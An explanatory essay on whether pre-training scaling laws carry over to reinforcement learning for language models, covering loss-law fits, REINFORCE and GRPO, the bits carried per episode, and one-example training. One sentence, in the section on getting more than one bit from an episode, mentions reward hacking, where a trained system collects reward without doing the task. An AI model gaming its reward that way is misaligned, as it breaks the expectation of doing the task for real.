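# Do Pre-training Scaling Laws Carry Over to Reinforcement Learning and Agents?

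## What the loss laws say and what changes when a model must act

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's performance to its number of adjustable weights (parameters), the amount of training data, and the compute used in training, counted in arithmetic operations on real numbers (FLOPs). The best-known laws describe the pre-training of language models, the stage in which a network learns to predict text from a very large collection gathered beforehand. These laws hold over many orders of magnitude, and developers use them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat.

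In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and is adjusted to score higher next time. Developers apply it to language models after pre-training to improve them at mathematics, programming and agent tasks, in which a model takes a long series of steps such as running commands or using a browser. Asking whether the regularity of pre-training carries over to reinforcement learning involves several separate questions that are easy to confuse.

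### The loss and its laws

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms); at 0.5, it would be 0.69, and at 1, it would be 0. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over billions or trillions of positions. The model predicts each token from the real text before it, even if its earlier predictions were wrong.

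Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The average loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, provided that the other resources were plentiful. In a power law, y = a·x^b, every doubling of x multiplies y by the same factor. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The exponents are more informative than the coefficients, which depend on how the text is split into tokens.

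In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) also found the pattern beyond text, in images, video, paired images and captions, and mathematical problems, once they added a constant to the power law. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that no model can remove, and the power-law term as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

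The form now in general use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted their final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, A/N^α is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on finite data for a finite number of steps.

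The formula yields a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and with fixed compute, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Minimising L under that constraint makes the best N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are roughly equal, both exponents are near one half, and the number of tokens should double whenever the number of parameters does. In practice the rule comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which was four times its size and had used the same compute, on a large range of evaluation tasks.

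Later work has corrected the fits in these papers in several places. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the printed formula did not fit them. Rounding had made the data exponent inaccurate, and the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors where it should have summed them.

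| Symbol | Meaning | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | loss of an ideal predictor, in nats | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | coefficient for model size | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | exponent for model size | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | coefficient for data | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | exponent for data | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| D/N | tokens per parameter that the fit implies | about 70 | about 20 |

The refit resolves an inconsistency in the 2022 formula, which implied about 70 tokens per parameter even though the team that published it trained Chinchilla on 20. For Chinchilla's N and D, the refitted formula predicts a loss of about 1.97 nats, of which 1.82 is irreducible, 0.08 comes from model size and 0.08 from data. Doubling both N and D takes four times the compute and lowers the loss only to about 1.94, but this removes about 22% of the loss that training can remove.

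Researchers took longer to explain why Kaplan and colleagues had arrived at such a different rule. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the parameter updates during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with more than 900 training runs and found that the schedule hardly mattered. They first reproduced the old result, with the best model size growing as C^0.86. Counting the compute of the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70, shortening the warm-up phase then lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the optimiser separately for each model size lowered it to about 0.52. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reproduced most of the gap just by changing which parameters they counted and which model sizes they considered.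 They took the Chinchilla formula, left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, considered only small models, as Kaplan and colleagues had, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also explained that the loss fell so slowly with compute in the older law because that law had no constant E. With E subtracted, the rest of the loss falls as C^−0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it.

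The best split between parameters and data is still in dispute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the ratio of 20 survives discrepancies of up to 15.2% in how one counts the original models' parameters. But Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that the most popular method of locating the optimum, which fits a parabola to the losses of differently sized models trained on equal budgets, has a built-in bias. On data from Meta's Llama 3 it overstates the best number of tokens by about 60%. And Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, reject the additive form itself. More data helps a large model more than a small one, and a plain sum of two penalties cannot express that. They raise the sum to a fitted power k:

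L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This cuts the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3, with the largest gains where N and D are badly out of balance. At the scale of the largest current models, the two formulas give best token ratios that differ by up to a factor of 100. That difference is a long extrapolation, because the formulas were fitted to runs of at most about 4 × 10^21 FLOPs, roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3.

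We can still predict quite precisely what loss a budget will achieve, even if we are unsure of the ideal split, because the loss barely changes with the split near the optimum. This is why the 60% error that Czech and colleagues found would waste only 6.5% of the compute. Two other limits matter more for what follows. First, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 rule is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget; developers often train small models far beyond it because small models cost less to run. Second, there is no settled explanation of why cross-entropy falls as a power law, a gap that *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) tries to narrow. Without such an explanation, we can't work out from theory whether the law will hold once the objective changes, so we have to measure it.

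### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent picks an action based on its current situation, or state, and the environment then produces a new state and perhaps a numerical reward. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and the return is the total reward from that episode. For a language model that solves mathematics problems, the state is the problem plus the model's output so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The reward might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

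The simplest way to improve a policy is an algorithm called REINFORCE, which dates from 1992 and underlies much of what came later. It runs the current policy for a whole episode and records every state, action and reward. For each step t it adds up the rewards from that step to the end, which gives G_t (many versions count later rewards for somewhat less). Then it changes the policy's parameters θ, in the form that *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes out, by

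θ ← θ + η · Σ_t G_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The small number η sets the step size. The update makes actions followed by high returns more likely. A negative G_t reverses the direction of the step, so the action becomes less likely.

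The update can be derived from the expected return, which is the sum over all possible episodes of probability times return. Its gradient is the sum of probability times return times the gradient of the log-probability. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The environment's probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient of the log-probability. The gradient of the expected return is therefore an average that one can estimate by running episodes, without knowing how the environment works.

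REINFORCE resembles next-token pre-training in that both follow the gradient of a log-probability. Pre-training raises the log-probability of the token that a human author wrote, with a weight of one at every position, whereas REINFORCE raises the log-probability of the token that the model chose, with a weight that depends on how the episode turned out. The two methods differ in four ways, which are the reason to doubt that the loss laws simply transfer.

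In pre-training, D counts tokens from a fixed collection. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data, and a poor policy produces poor data. Suppose that only one action earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the policy picks the right one once in a thousand episodes. In the other 999 episodes every G_t is zero, and the update above changes nothing. A supervised learner shown the right action would get a large update from every example. The agent must find good behaviour before it can learn from it, a difficulty known as exploration. Interconnects' *Scaling laws for robotics & RL*, a 2023 newsletter essay, argued that the central problems of reinforcement learning were environments, exploration and generalisation, not scaling. The essay concerned robots and game-playing agents, most of which started from no knowledge. A pre-trained language model already gives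 some probability to sensible actions, which makes exploration easier but does not remove the problem.

Feedback is also sparse in reinforcement learning. In pre-training, a model gets a correction at every token, but a model that writes several thousand tokens of reasoning and then gets the answer wrong receives a single number for the whole attempt, which doesn't show where the mistake was. The maximum information an episode can carry can be calculated fairly exactly, in bits.

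A model that must act is judged by its return, which can improve at a different rate from its loss. Cross-entropy averages over all tokens, and most tokens in a document have little bearing on whether a program runs or a proof holds. Henighan and colleagues found an early example of this difference in image models. They took models trained to generate images and trained them further to classify images. Classification kept improving with model size even in the range where the generative loss had almost stopped falling, so the last small improvements in loss evidently reflected something useful. A flattening loss curve therefore need not mean that usefulness has flattened, and a forecaster who looks only at loss may miss what matters for a task.

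The remaining difference is that the designer of the task chooses the scale of the return. Return has no natural unit, unlike loss, for which switching from nats to bits multiplies every value by the same constant and leaves the exponents unchanged. Consider a game with many levels, in which every doubling of training compute lets the agent clear one more level. If the final score is the number of levels cleared, it grows with the logarithm of compute. If the designer makes the score double with each level, it grows in proportion to compute, a power law with an exponent of 1, even though the agents play exactly as before. In *Proposal*, a plan for experiments on how reinforcement learning agents generalise, Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner recommended holding performance at a fixed level because it is measured on a "somewhat arbitrary scale" that could make simple relationships look complicated.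 Researchers have since avoided the problem, chiefly by measuring performance as the least compute that reaches a given return (intrinsic performance) or by rating players against one another (Elo scores).

### Three senses of carrying over

"Do scaling laws carry over?" can mean three things, and it helps to give each a name.

*Same form* means that agents' performance, on some sensible measure, follows a smooth formula of the pre-training type, such as a power law in model size, amount of experience or compute. The exponent can take any value.

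*Prediction* means that we can tell in advance, from two models' pre-training losses, which will perform better as an agent after reinforcement learning, and by how much. Supervised training provides an early hint that this is possible. Henighan and colleagues tested models on mathematics problems harder than those in the training data, and found that the results depended mainly on how well a model did on the training distribution and hardly on its size as such. However, those models never received a reward, and the harder problems came from the same generator as the training data.

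*Equal gains* means that extra compute improves reinforcement learning as much as it improves pre-training. It is the most demanding of the three and the hardest to state, because it needs a common measure of improvement. One reasonable measure is the share of remaining error that a tenfold increase in compute removes. In pre-training, such an increase removes about a third of the reducible loss.

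An invented example shows how some of these claims can hold while others fail. Suppose that a family of coding agents fails on a share of tasks that falls exactly as C^−0.05, where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. *Same form* holds perfectly. But *Equal gains* fails badly, because halving the failures takes 2^20 (about a million) times the compute, whereas halving the reducible pre-training loss takes about 50 times the compute at an exponent of 0.178. Now suppose that two pre-trained models start this training with the same average loss on a mixed test set, but one is better at news and the other is better at code. The first fails on 80% of the tasks at first and the second on 40%, and both improve with the same exponent. Both follow a clean power law, but the difference in their failure rates could not be predicted from their average loss.

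*Prediction* can also hold where *same form* fails. If a task accepts only one particular string of 50 tokens, the chance that a model produces it is e^(−50ℓ), where ℓ is the model's average loss on those tokens. The model succeeds 0.7% of the time at ℓ = 0.10, about 8% at 0.05, and about 37% at 0.02. The loss determines the success rate exactly, but the two curves have different shapes. If ℓ falls as a power law in compute, the success rate does not follow a power law. It stays near zero for a long time, climbs, and then levels off towards 100%. Real tasks accept many answers and real agents can correct their mistakes, so the numbers would differ, but an S-shaped success rate could still plausibly accompany a smooth loss curve.

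These distinctions matter to people who forecast AI progress because they want to know how useful agents will be, but loss is what extrapolates well. Forecasters assume *prediction* when they extend a loss curve to a model trained on ten times the compute and conclude that the model will be able to do a certain kind of office work. They assume *equal gains* when they learn that a company plans to spend ten times more on reinforcement learning and expect a jump similar to the one from ten times more pre-training. A power law that closely fits agents' results in a single video game doesn't support either inference.

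Meulemans and colleagues responded to XLand, a simulated world in which DeepMind had trained agents on many different generated games. Some readers had compared it with the GPT models as a sign of what was coming. Meulemans and colleagues pointed out that a language model trains on the same languages in which people will later use it, while XLand was far from any real task. Extrapolating from XLand would therefore require knowing how compute requirements grow with the complexity of the problem, a variable that the language-model laws do not contain. They considered this relationship crucial to how far such results should change expectations about when advanced AI will arrive. They proposed experiments but reported no results, and they thought it unclear whether clean laws exist for how such agents generalise.

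## How much each training example can teach

Information theory measures both a token of text and an episode of reinforcement learning in bits, so the two can be compared. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model gives an event probability q and the event happens, the event carries −log₂ q bits. A token that the model gave a probability of 25% therefore carries 2 bits, which equals the loss of 1.39 nats in the earlier example.

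### Bits per token and bits per episode

Suppose that a model attempts a task and an automatic check returns only pass or fail. If the model passes with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a pass would carry about 10 bits, but it happens only once in a thousand attempts, and each of the 999 failures carries 0.0014 bits. The average is about 0.011 bits. The formula is symmetric, so a task that the model passes 99.9% of the time is just as uninformative.

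Pre-training on 10,000 tokens at 2 bits each supplies 20,000 bits. An episode of the same length supplies at most one bit, from whether it passes or fails. Pre-training therefore supplies 20,000 times as much information at a pass rate of 50%, and about 1.75 million times as much at 0.1%. The hardware widens this gap somewhat. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that a model has to write an episode one token at a time, which takes more computing time than processing the same amount of finished text in parallel.

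The table compares the information in the correct answer with the information in a reward at different pass rates, for single-token answers.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the correct answer | Average bits from a pass-or-fail reward | Average attempts up to the first pass | Chance that 16 attempts include both a pass and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 | 10 | 81% |
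| 1% | 6.6 | 0.081 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.011 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 0.0015 | 10,000 | 0.16% |

The less a model knows, the more it learns from being shown a correct answer and the less it learns from a reward. A model that starts at a pass rate of 0.01% must improve a hundredfold before the average reward carries a tenth of a bit of information. The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel built his version of the argument on this point. He concludes that pre-training has to bring the model to a workable pass rate before reinforcement learning can start, and the 2026 essay accepts this conclusion, though it disputes much else.

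### When every attempt fails

A model that passes a task with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to pass once, and about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of passing at least once. At a pass rate of 0.1% and 10,000 tokens per attempt, the first pass takes about 10 million tokens on average. The pass/fail results of those thousand attempts provide about 11 bits of information in total, and about 10 of them come from the one attempt that passed.

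Current algorithms learn even less from failure than H(p) suggests. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers builds on group methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, often 8 or 16. GRPO then gives each attempt an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, and uses the advantage where REINFORCE uses the return. If one attempt in 16 passes, its advantage is 15/16 and each failure gets −1/16, so the update favours the passing attempt. If all 16 fail, or all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

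At a pass rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a pass. Groups with no passes quickly become less common as the pass rate rises. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that about 18.5% of groups fail completely at a pass rate of 10%, and only 0.33% do at 30%. Groups that contain both passes and failures also differ in how strong a training signal they give. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), which uses the plain advantage described above, the signal scales with the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it is 250 times weaker at 0.1% than at 50%. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the variance of a prompt's rewards controls the size of its gradient.

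How often this happens depends on the tasks. *Selective Rollout* (2026) trained agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and found that the share of groups with identical rewards varied between 10% and 90% from one iteration to the next, with a mean of 42%. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained only on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The reward signal vanished, and the update came mostly from a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems with no correct attempt and performance across training checkpoints. This is weaker evidence, because a worse model will fail more problems whatever made it worse.

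Developers have several ways around the dead groups, but each has drawbacks. One is to draw extra prompts and discard those whose attempts all agree, but the discarded attempts still use compute, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. Its method predicts a prompt's difficulty before the model attempts it. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* makes a few attempts at every prompt, then uses the rest of the budget on the prompts whose results vary most. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model enough of the opening of a reference solution to bring the pass rate near a target, and removes this help at test time. The model can then learn from problems it could not otherwise solve, though part of the information comes from the reference solution. All these methods move p closer to 50%, but a pass-or-fail episode still provides at most one bit of information.

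The same difficulty arises as the model improves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, warns that the range of useful prompts shrinks because all the answers in a group are correct on easy prompts. A fixed collection of prompts therefore supplies fewer bits as training goes on, and the developer has to keep finding harder ones.

### From bits to compute and to weights

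The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known case that this should worry forecasters in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He puts the most a model can learn from one token at about 16 bits, the information needed to pick it from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 late in pre-training, when it can predict most of the text. For reinforcement learning, he uses the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose later version wrote about 23,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and gets less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, he guesses that an episode needs a million tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million. Overall, he estimates that the shift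 to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

The figure of 3 bits per token looks too high as a measure of what pre-training teaches. Ord checks it against the size of GPT-4, which he puts at about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. To hold 3 bits for every token, the model would have to store 3 × 10¹³ bits, or about 30 per parameter. Experiments with synthetic data have found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would give the same model only 0.2 bits per training token.

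The loss formula leads to a similar number. The refitted law predicts that Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.15 nats per token above the irreducible floor. For an ideal learner, that excess, about 0.2 bits, is the information a token carries about the regularities of text. The agreement is partly luck, since one number is an average over training and the other describes the end of training. Still, both suggest that Ord's gap should be smaller by a factor of about 15. The remaining gap is still very large, at 2,000 to 1 for episodes of 10,000 tokens and 200,000 to 1 for episodes of a million.

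In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab turned the bit count into a testable prediction. The paper studies low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on instead. Each weight matrix W becomes W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are thin matrices. The rank is the number of columns in B, and the smallest possible rank is 1. If reinforcement learning supplies very few bits, even a rank-1 add-on should have room for all of them.

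The argument that each episode teaches only a few bits follows from the form of the REINFORCE update, which multiplies a direction, ∇ log π, by the advantage. The direction depends on the model's output and weights, not on the hidden rule that decides which answers earn a reward. All the update's information about that rule must therefore come from the advantage, which is a single number. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about the rule, regardless of model size or episode length. A policy that never earns a reward always has the same advantage, so the bound is zero.

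The prediction held when Schulman and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per attempt, the training supplied about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 add-on with 3 million parameters matched training of the full network. In supervised training on larger datasets, by contrast, low-rank add-ons fell behind once they apparently reached their capacity. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning over 5.3 million episodes, which by the same count supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Schulman and colleagues predicted that a small add-on could reproduce its training too.

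These results fit the bound, but a small add-on would also suffice if the tasks required little change to the model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence for this second explanation in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained just 13 numbers, totalling 26 bytes, inside a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Training with GRPO raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. The run had 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the data, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers could hold only 208 bits, so a shortage of bits from the reward was not what limited the result.

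Some of that gain may come from how the test was set up. In a second set of experiments, the same model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 parameters raised its score only to 91.8%. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training.

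### Why a few bits can go a long way

Ord raised the main objection to his own argument, which is that bit counts are only upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an attempt at a task succeeded is always relevant to that task, unlike the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, which is relevant to almost nothing.

Morris and colleagues compared supervised training and reinforcement learning directly, using the same 13 parameters. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% on GSM8K, against 91% for reinforcement learning. Each worked solution contains far more information than a reward, but the loss treats every token as equally important, so incidental wording takes up some of the limited capacity needed for the method. In reinforcement learning, features of an attempt that affect the reward consistently correlate with it,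 while irrelevant features average out over repeated attempts. Supervised training did much better with at least a million parameters, so the advantage of reinforcement learning here is that it needs fewer parameters to store what it learns. The supervised training also used solutions from the dataset, not the model's own, which may have put it at a further disadvantage.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes the same effect as a ratio of signal to noise. For any one task, most pre-training gradients are noise because they improve the prediction of tokens that don't affect the outcome. The essay, which is explicitly speculative, emphasizes that reinforcement learning often produces large gains within ten update steps, while ten steps of pre-training achieve almost nothing. This comparison is lopsided because a step of reinforcement learning can contain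 a thousand long attempts and starts from a model already trained on trillions of tokens. According to the essay, reinforcement learning works when the desired behaviour is only a few bits away from what the model already does, and could not teach a language from nothing.

Rewards in reinforcement learning also give the model feedback on its own mistakes. In pre-training, the model always continues from real text, so it gets little practice in the situations its own errors create. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* identifies learning from these situations as the main strength of training a model on its own attempts, and sparse feedback as the major drawback.

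So a small number of bits can greatly improve a skill that is already within reach. If Ord is right, they can't easily improve everything else at the same time. He expects reinforcement learning to give models depth on the tasks developers choose, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with each larger pre-trained model. He cites DeepMind's early game-playing agents as a precedent. They became superhuman at one game, and training on it usually impeded learning another. This remains a hypothesis for language models, and the bit count alone doesn't establish it.

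The bit count also doesn't establish that extra compute brings smaller gains in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. Ord connected the two claims in a companion essay, *How Well Does RL Scale*, which estimates how much compute each kind of training needs for a similar improvement. A commenter replied that a constant disadvantage cannot explain a difference in slope. If each bit takes 10,000 times as much compute, the whole curve moves to the right on a logarithmic axis but keeps its shape, because only the power law's coefficient changes, not its exponent.

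The exponent falls only if each bit takes more compute to obtain as training goes on. Longer episodes would have that effect. If episode length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, n episodes use about n² tokens, and the number of bits grows only as the square root of compute. If performance follows a power law in bits with exponent b, its exponent in compute is then b/2. Prompts on which the model always passes or always fails would reduce the number of bits further. A developer can counter both effects by limiting episode length and adding prompts of suitable difficulty, so the exponent has to be measured.

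### Getting more than one bit from an episode

The one-bit limit comes from combining a pass-or-fail reward with a policy-gradient algorithm, and researchers can change either. The simplest change is to give partial credit. A reward recorded as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Rewarding individual steps provides more information but creates new ways for training to fail. In *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a small personal experiment, supervised learning converged in 2 episodes, while pass-or-fail learning needed a number of episodes that grew as n^0.89 with the problem size n. The version with step rewards failed completely because of reward hacking, in which the system collects reward without doing the task.

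Another old remedy is a value function, a second predictor that estimates the eventual return from an unfinished attempt. It gives feedback before the attempt ends, which helps assign credit over long tasks. But it learns from the same rewards as the policy, so it mostly makes better use of information from earlier episodes. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, value functions have done worse on language models than the simpler group methods.

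A stronger model can supply much more information per training example. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own attempts and a teacher model grades every token. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that the company used this method to reach 70% accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, after 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. The method uses far less compute, but someone must first train a teacher that can solve the problems, so it is better at passing on an existing ability than at discovering a new one.

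Written feedback is another dense signal. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a system that writes prompts for another model converged in fewer than half the steps when it received written critiques of its earlier failures.

An agent's environment also produces information that a policy gradient does not train the model to predict, such as a program's error message or a web page, each containing hundreds of tokens. An algorithm that also trained the agent to predict these observations would have a signal almost as dense as that of pre-training. *LoRA Without Regret* accordingly notes that its estimate of one bit per episode may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An earlier tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), similarly describes data efficiency as depending on what information an agent seeks, how it seeks it and what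 it retains.

### What counts as an example

Reinforcement learning can look extremely inefficient or extremely efficient with data, depending on whether one counts distinct prompts, episodes, generated tokens or FLOPs. These counts can differ widely because a model can attempt the same prompt a million times and write something different each time. In pre-training they stay roughly proportional, because each document usually passes through the model only once or a few times.

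In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same result. The model's average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with the single problem and to 35.9% with the larger set.

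Each update step used 128 copies of the problem with 8 attempts at each, or 1,024 episodes. The longer runs lasted about 2,000 steps, with at most 3,072 tokens per attempt. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. These figures give the following totals for one of the longer runs.

| Unit | Amount in a run of 2,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | 1 |
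| Episodes | about 2 million |
| Generated tokens | at most 6.3 billion |
| Training compute | at most about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
| Information from rewards | at most 2 million bits |

The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning needs few distinct prompts to improve this model, though it may still need many attempts at them. *Beyond Variance* (2026) uses the same design with two prompts, which it repeats at every update.

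It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the content of the reward. One of the problems that worked well is to calculate the speed of wind on a sail. Its official answer is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%. The reward therefore pushed the model towards the less accurate answer, but its general mathematics still improved.

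Wang and colleagues found that part of the gain came from the model learning the expected answer format, whether it trained on one problem or many. When they trained the model without a reward, using only a term that encourages varied output, its score on MATH500 still rose by 27.4 points. With the reward, their tests of each component suggested that the policy gradient was the main source of improvement. The score kept rising long after the model had learned to solve the training problem almost every time, when each reward carried very little information. These results suggest that a benchmark gain is a poor measure of how many bits a model has learned.

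Two further results fit the account above. Almost every problem Wang and colleagues tried produced a gain of about 30 points or more, and the exceptions were problems where the model had trouble earning any reward. The gains also spread beyond the subject of the training problem. Training on one geometry problem often helped with algebra, and *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. This spread is some evidence against Ord's expectation of narrow gains. But if the training mainly drew out abilities the model already had, the spread is little evidence on whether reinforcement learning can add broad new ones.

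How much a model learns from each attempt matters most when attempts are scarce. In mathematics and programming, developers can generate more attempts by spending more on compute. Ordinary websites are harder to practise on, and Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that this partly explains the slow progress in teaching models to use them. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but they can't all practise on the same online shop, because the shop will block them. Developers can build imitation websites, but doing so is expensive. For tasks such as building a company or winning an election, each attempt takes months or years and nobody can replay it, so a method that needs thousands of attempts to learn each lesson is of little use, however cheap compute becomes.

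## What pre-training must provide for reinforcement learning to work

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces. A pre-trained model is therefore a good starting point if it succeeds on most prompts within the number of attempts that a developer can run. Pre-training loss does not measure this directly, because it is an average over prompts.

### A lower loss with fewer successes

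Suppose two hypothetical models are tested on prompts that each have one right answer. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 1% on every prompt. Model B gives it 90% on half of the prompts and one in a million on the other half. Model A has the clearly better average loss on the right answers. Its loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats, while B's is the average of −ln 0.9 and −ln 0.000001, or about 7.0 nats.

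If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability q, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Pass@k is the average of this probability over all prompts.

| Attempts per prompt (k) | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 16 | 15% | 50% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

Almost all of B's loss comes from prompts that it practically never solves. If more pre-training raised its chance of solving those prompts from one in a million to one in a thousand, its loss would halve to 3.5 nats, but its pass@16 would rise by less than one percentage point.

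The two models would also respond differently to reinforcement learning. With GRPO and groups of 16 attempts, about 15% of A's groups contain both a pass and a failure, and these groups are spread over all the prompts. B gets plenty of signal on the easy half of the prompts, where it has little left to gain, but on the hard half only about one group in 60,000 contains a pass. B would quickly climb from 45% to about 50% and then stall, unless what it learned on the easy prompts helped with the hard ones. A would start slowly but could keep improving on all the prompts, so the better starting point depends on the training budget.

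### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turned this idea into a definition. Let x be a prompt drawn from a distribution μ, and y a complete response. A reference policy π gives the response probability π(y|x), and the trained model gives it π̂(y|x). The *coverage profile* is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ], with x drawn from μ and y from π(·|x)

Suppose we draw a prompt, then draw a response to it from the reference policy. Cov_N is the probability that the model is at least N times less likely to produce that response than the reference policy is. Despite its name, Cov_N measures what the model fails to cover, so lower is better. N corresponds roughly to the number of attempts one can make.

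In the example, the reference policy always gives the right answer. Model A's ratio is 100 on every prompt, so its Cov_N is 1 up to N = 100 and 0 beyond that. Model B's Cov_N is 0.5 for every N from 2 to a million. The two profiles therefore cross at N = 100, which can't be seen from the single loss figure.

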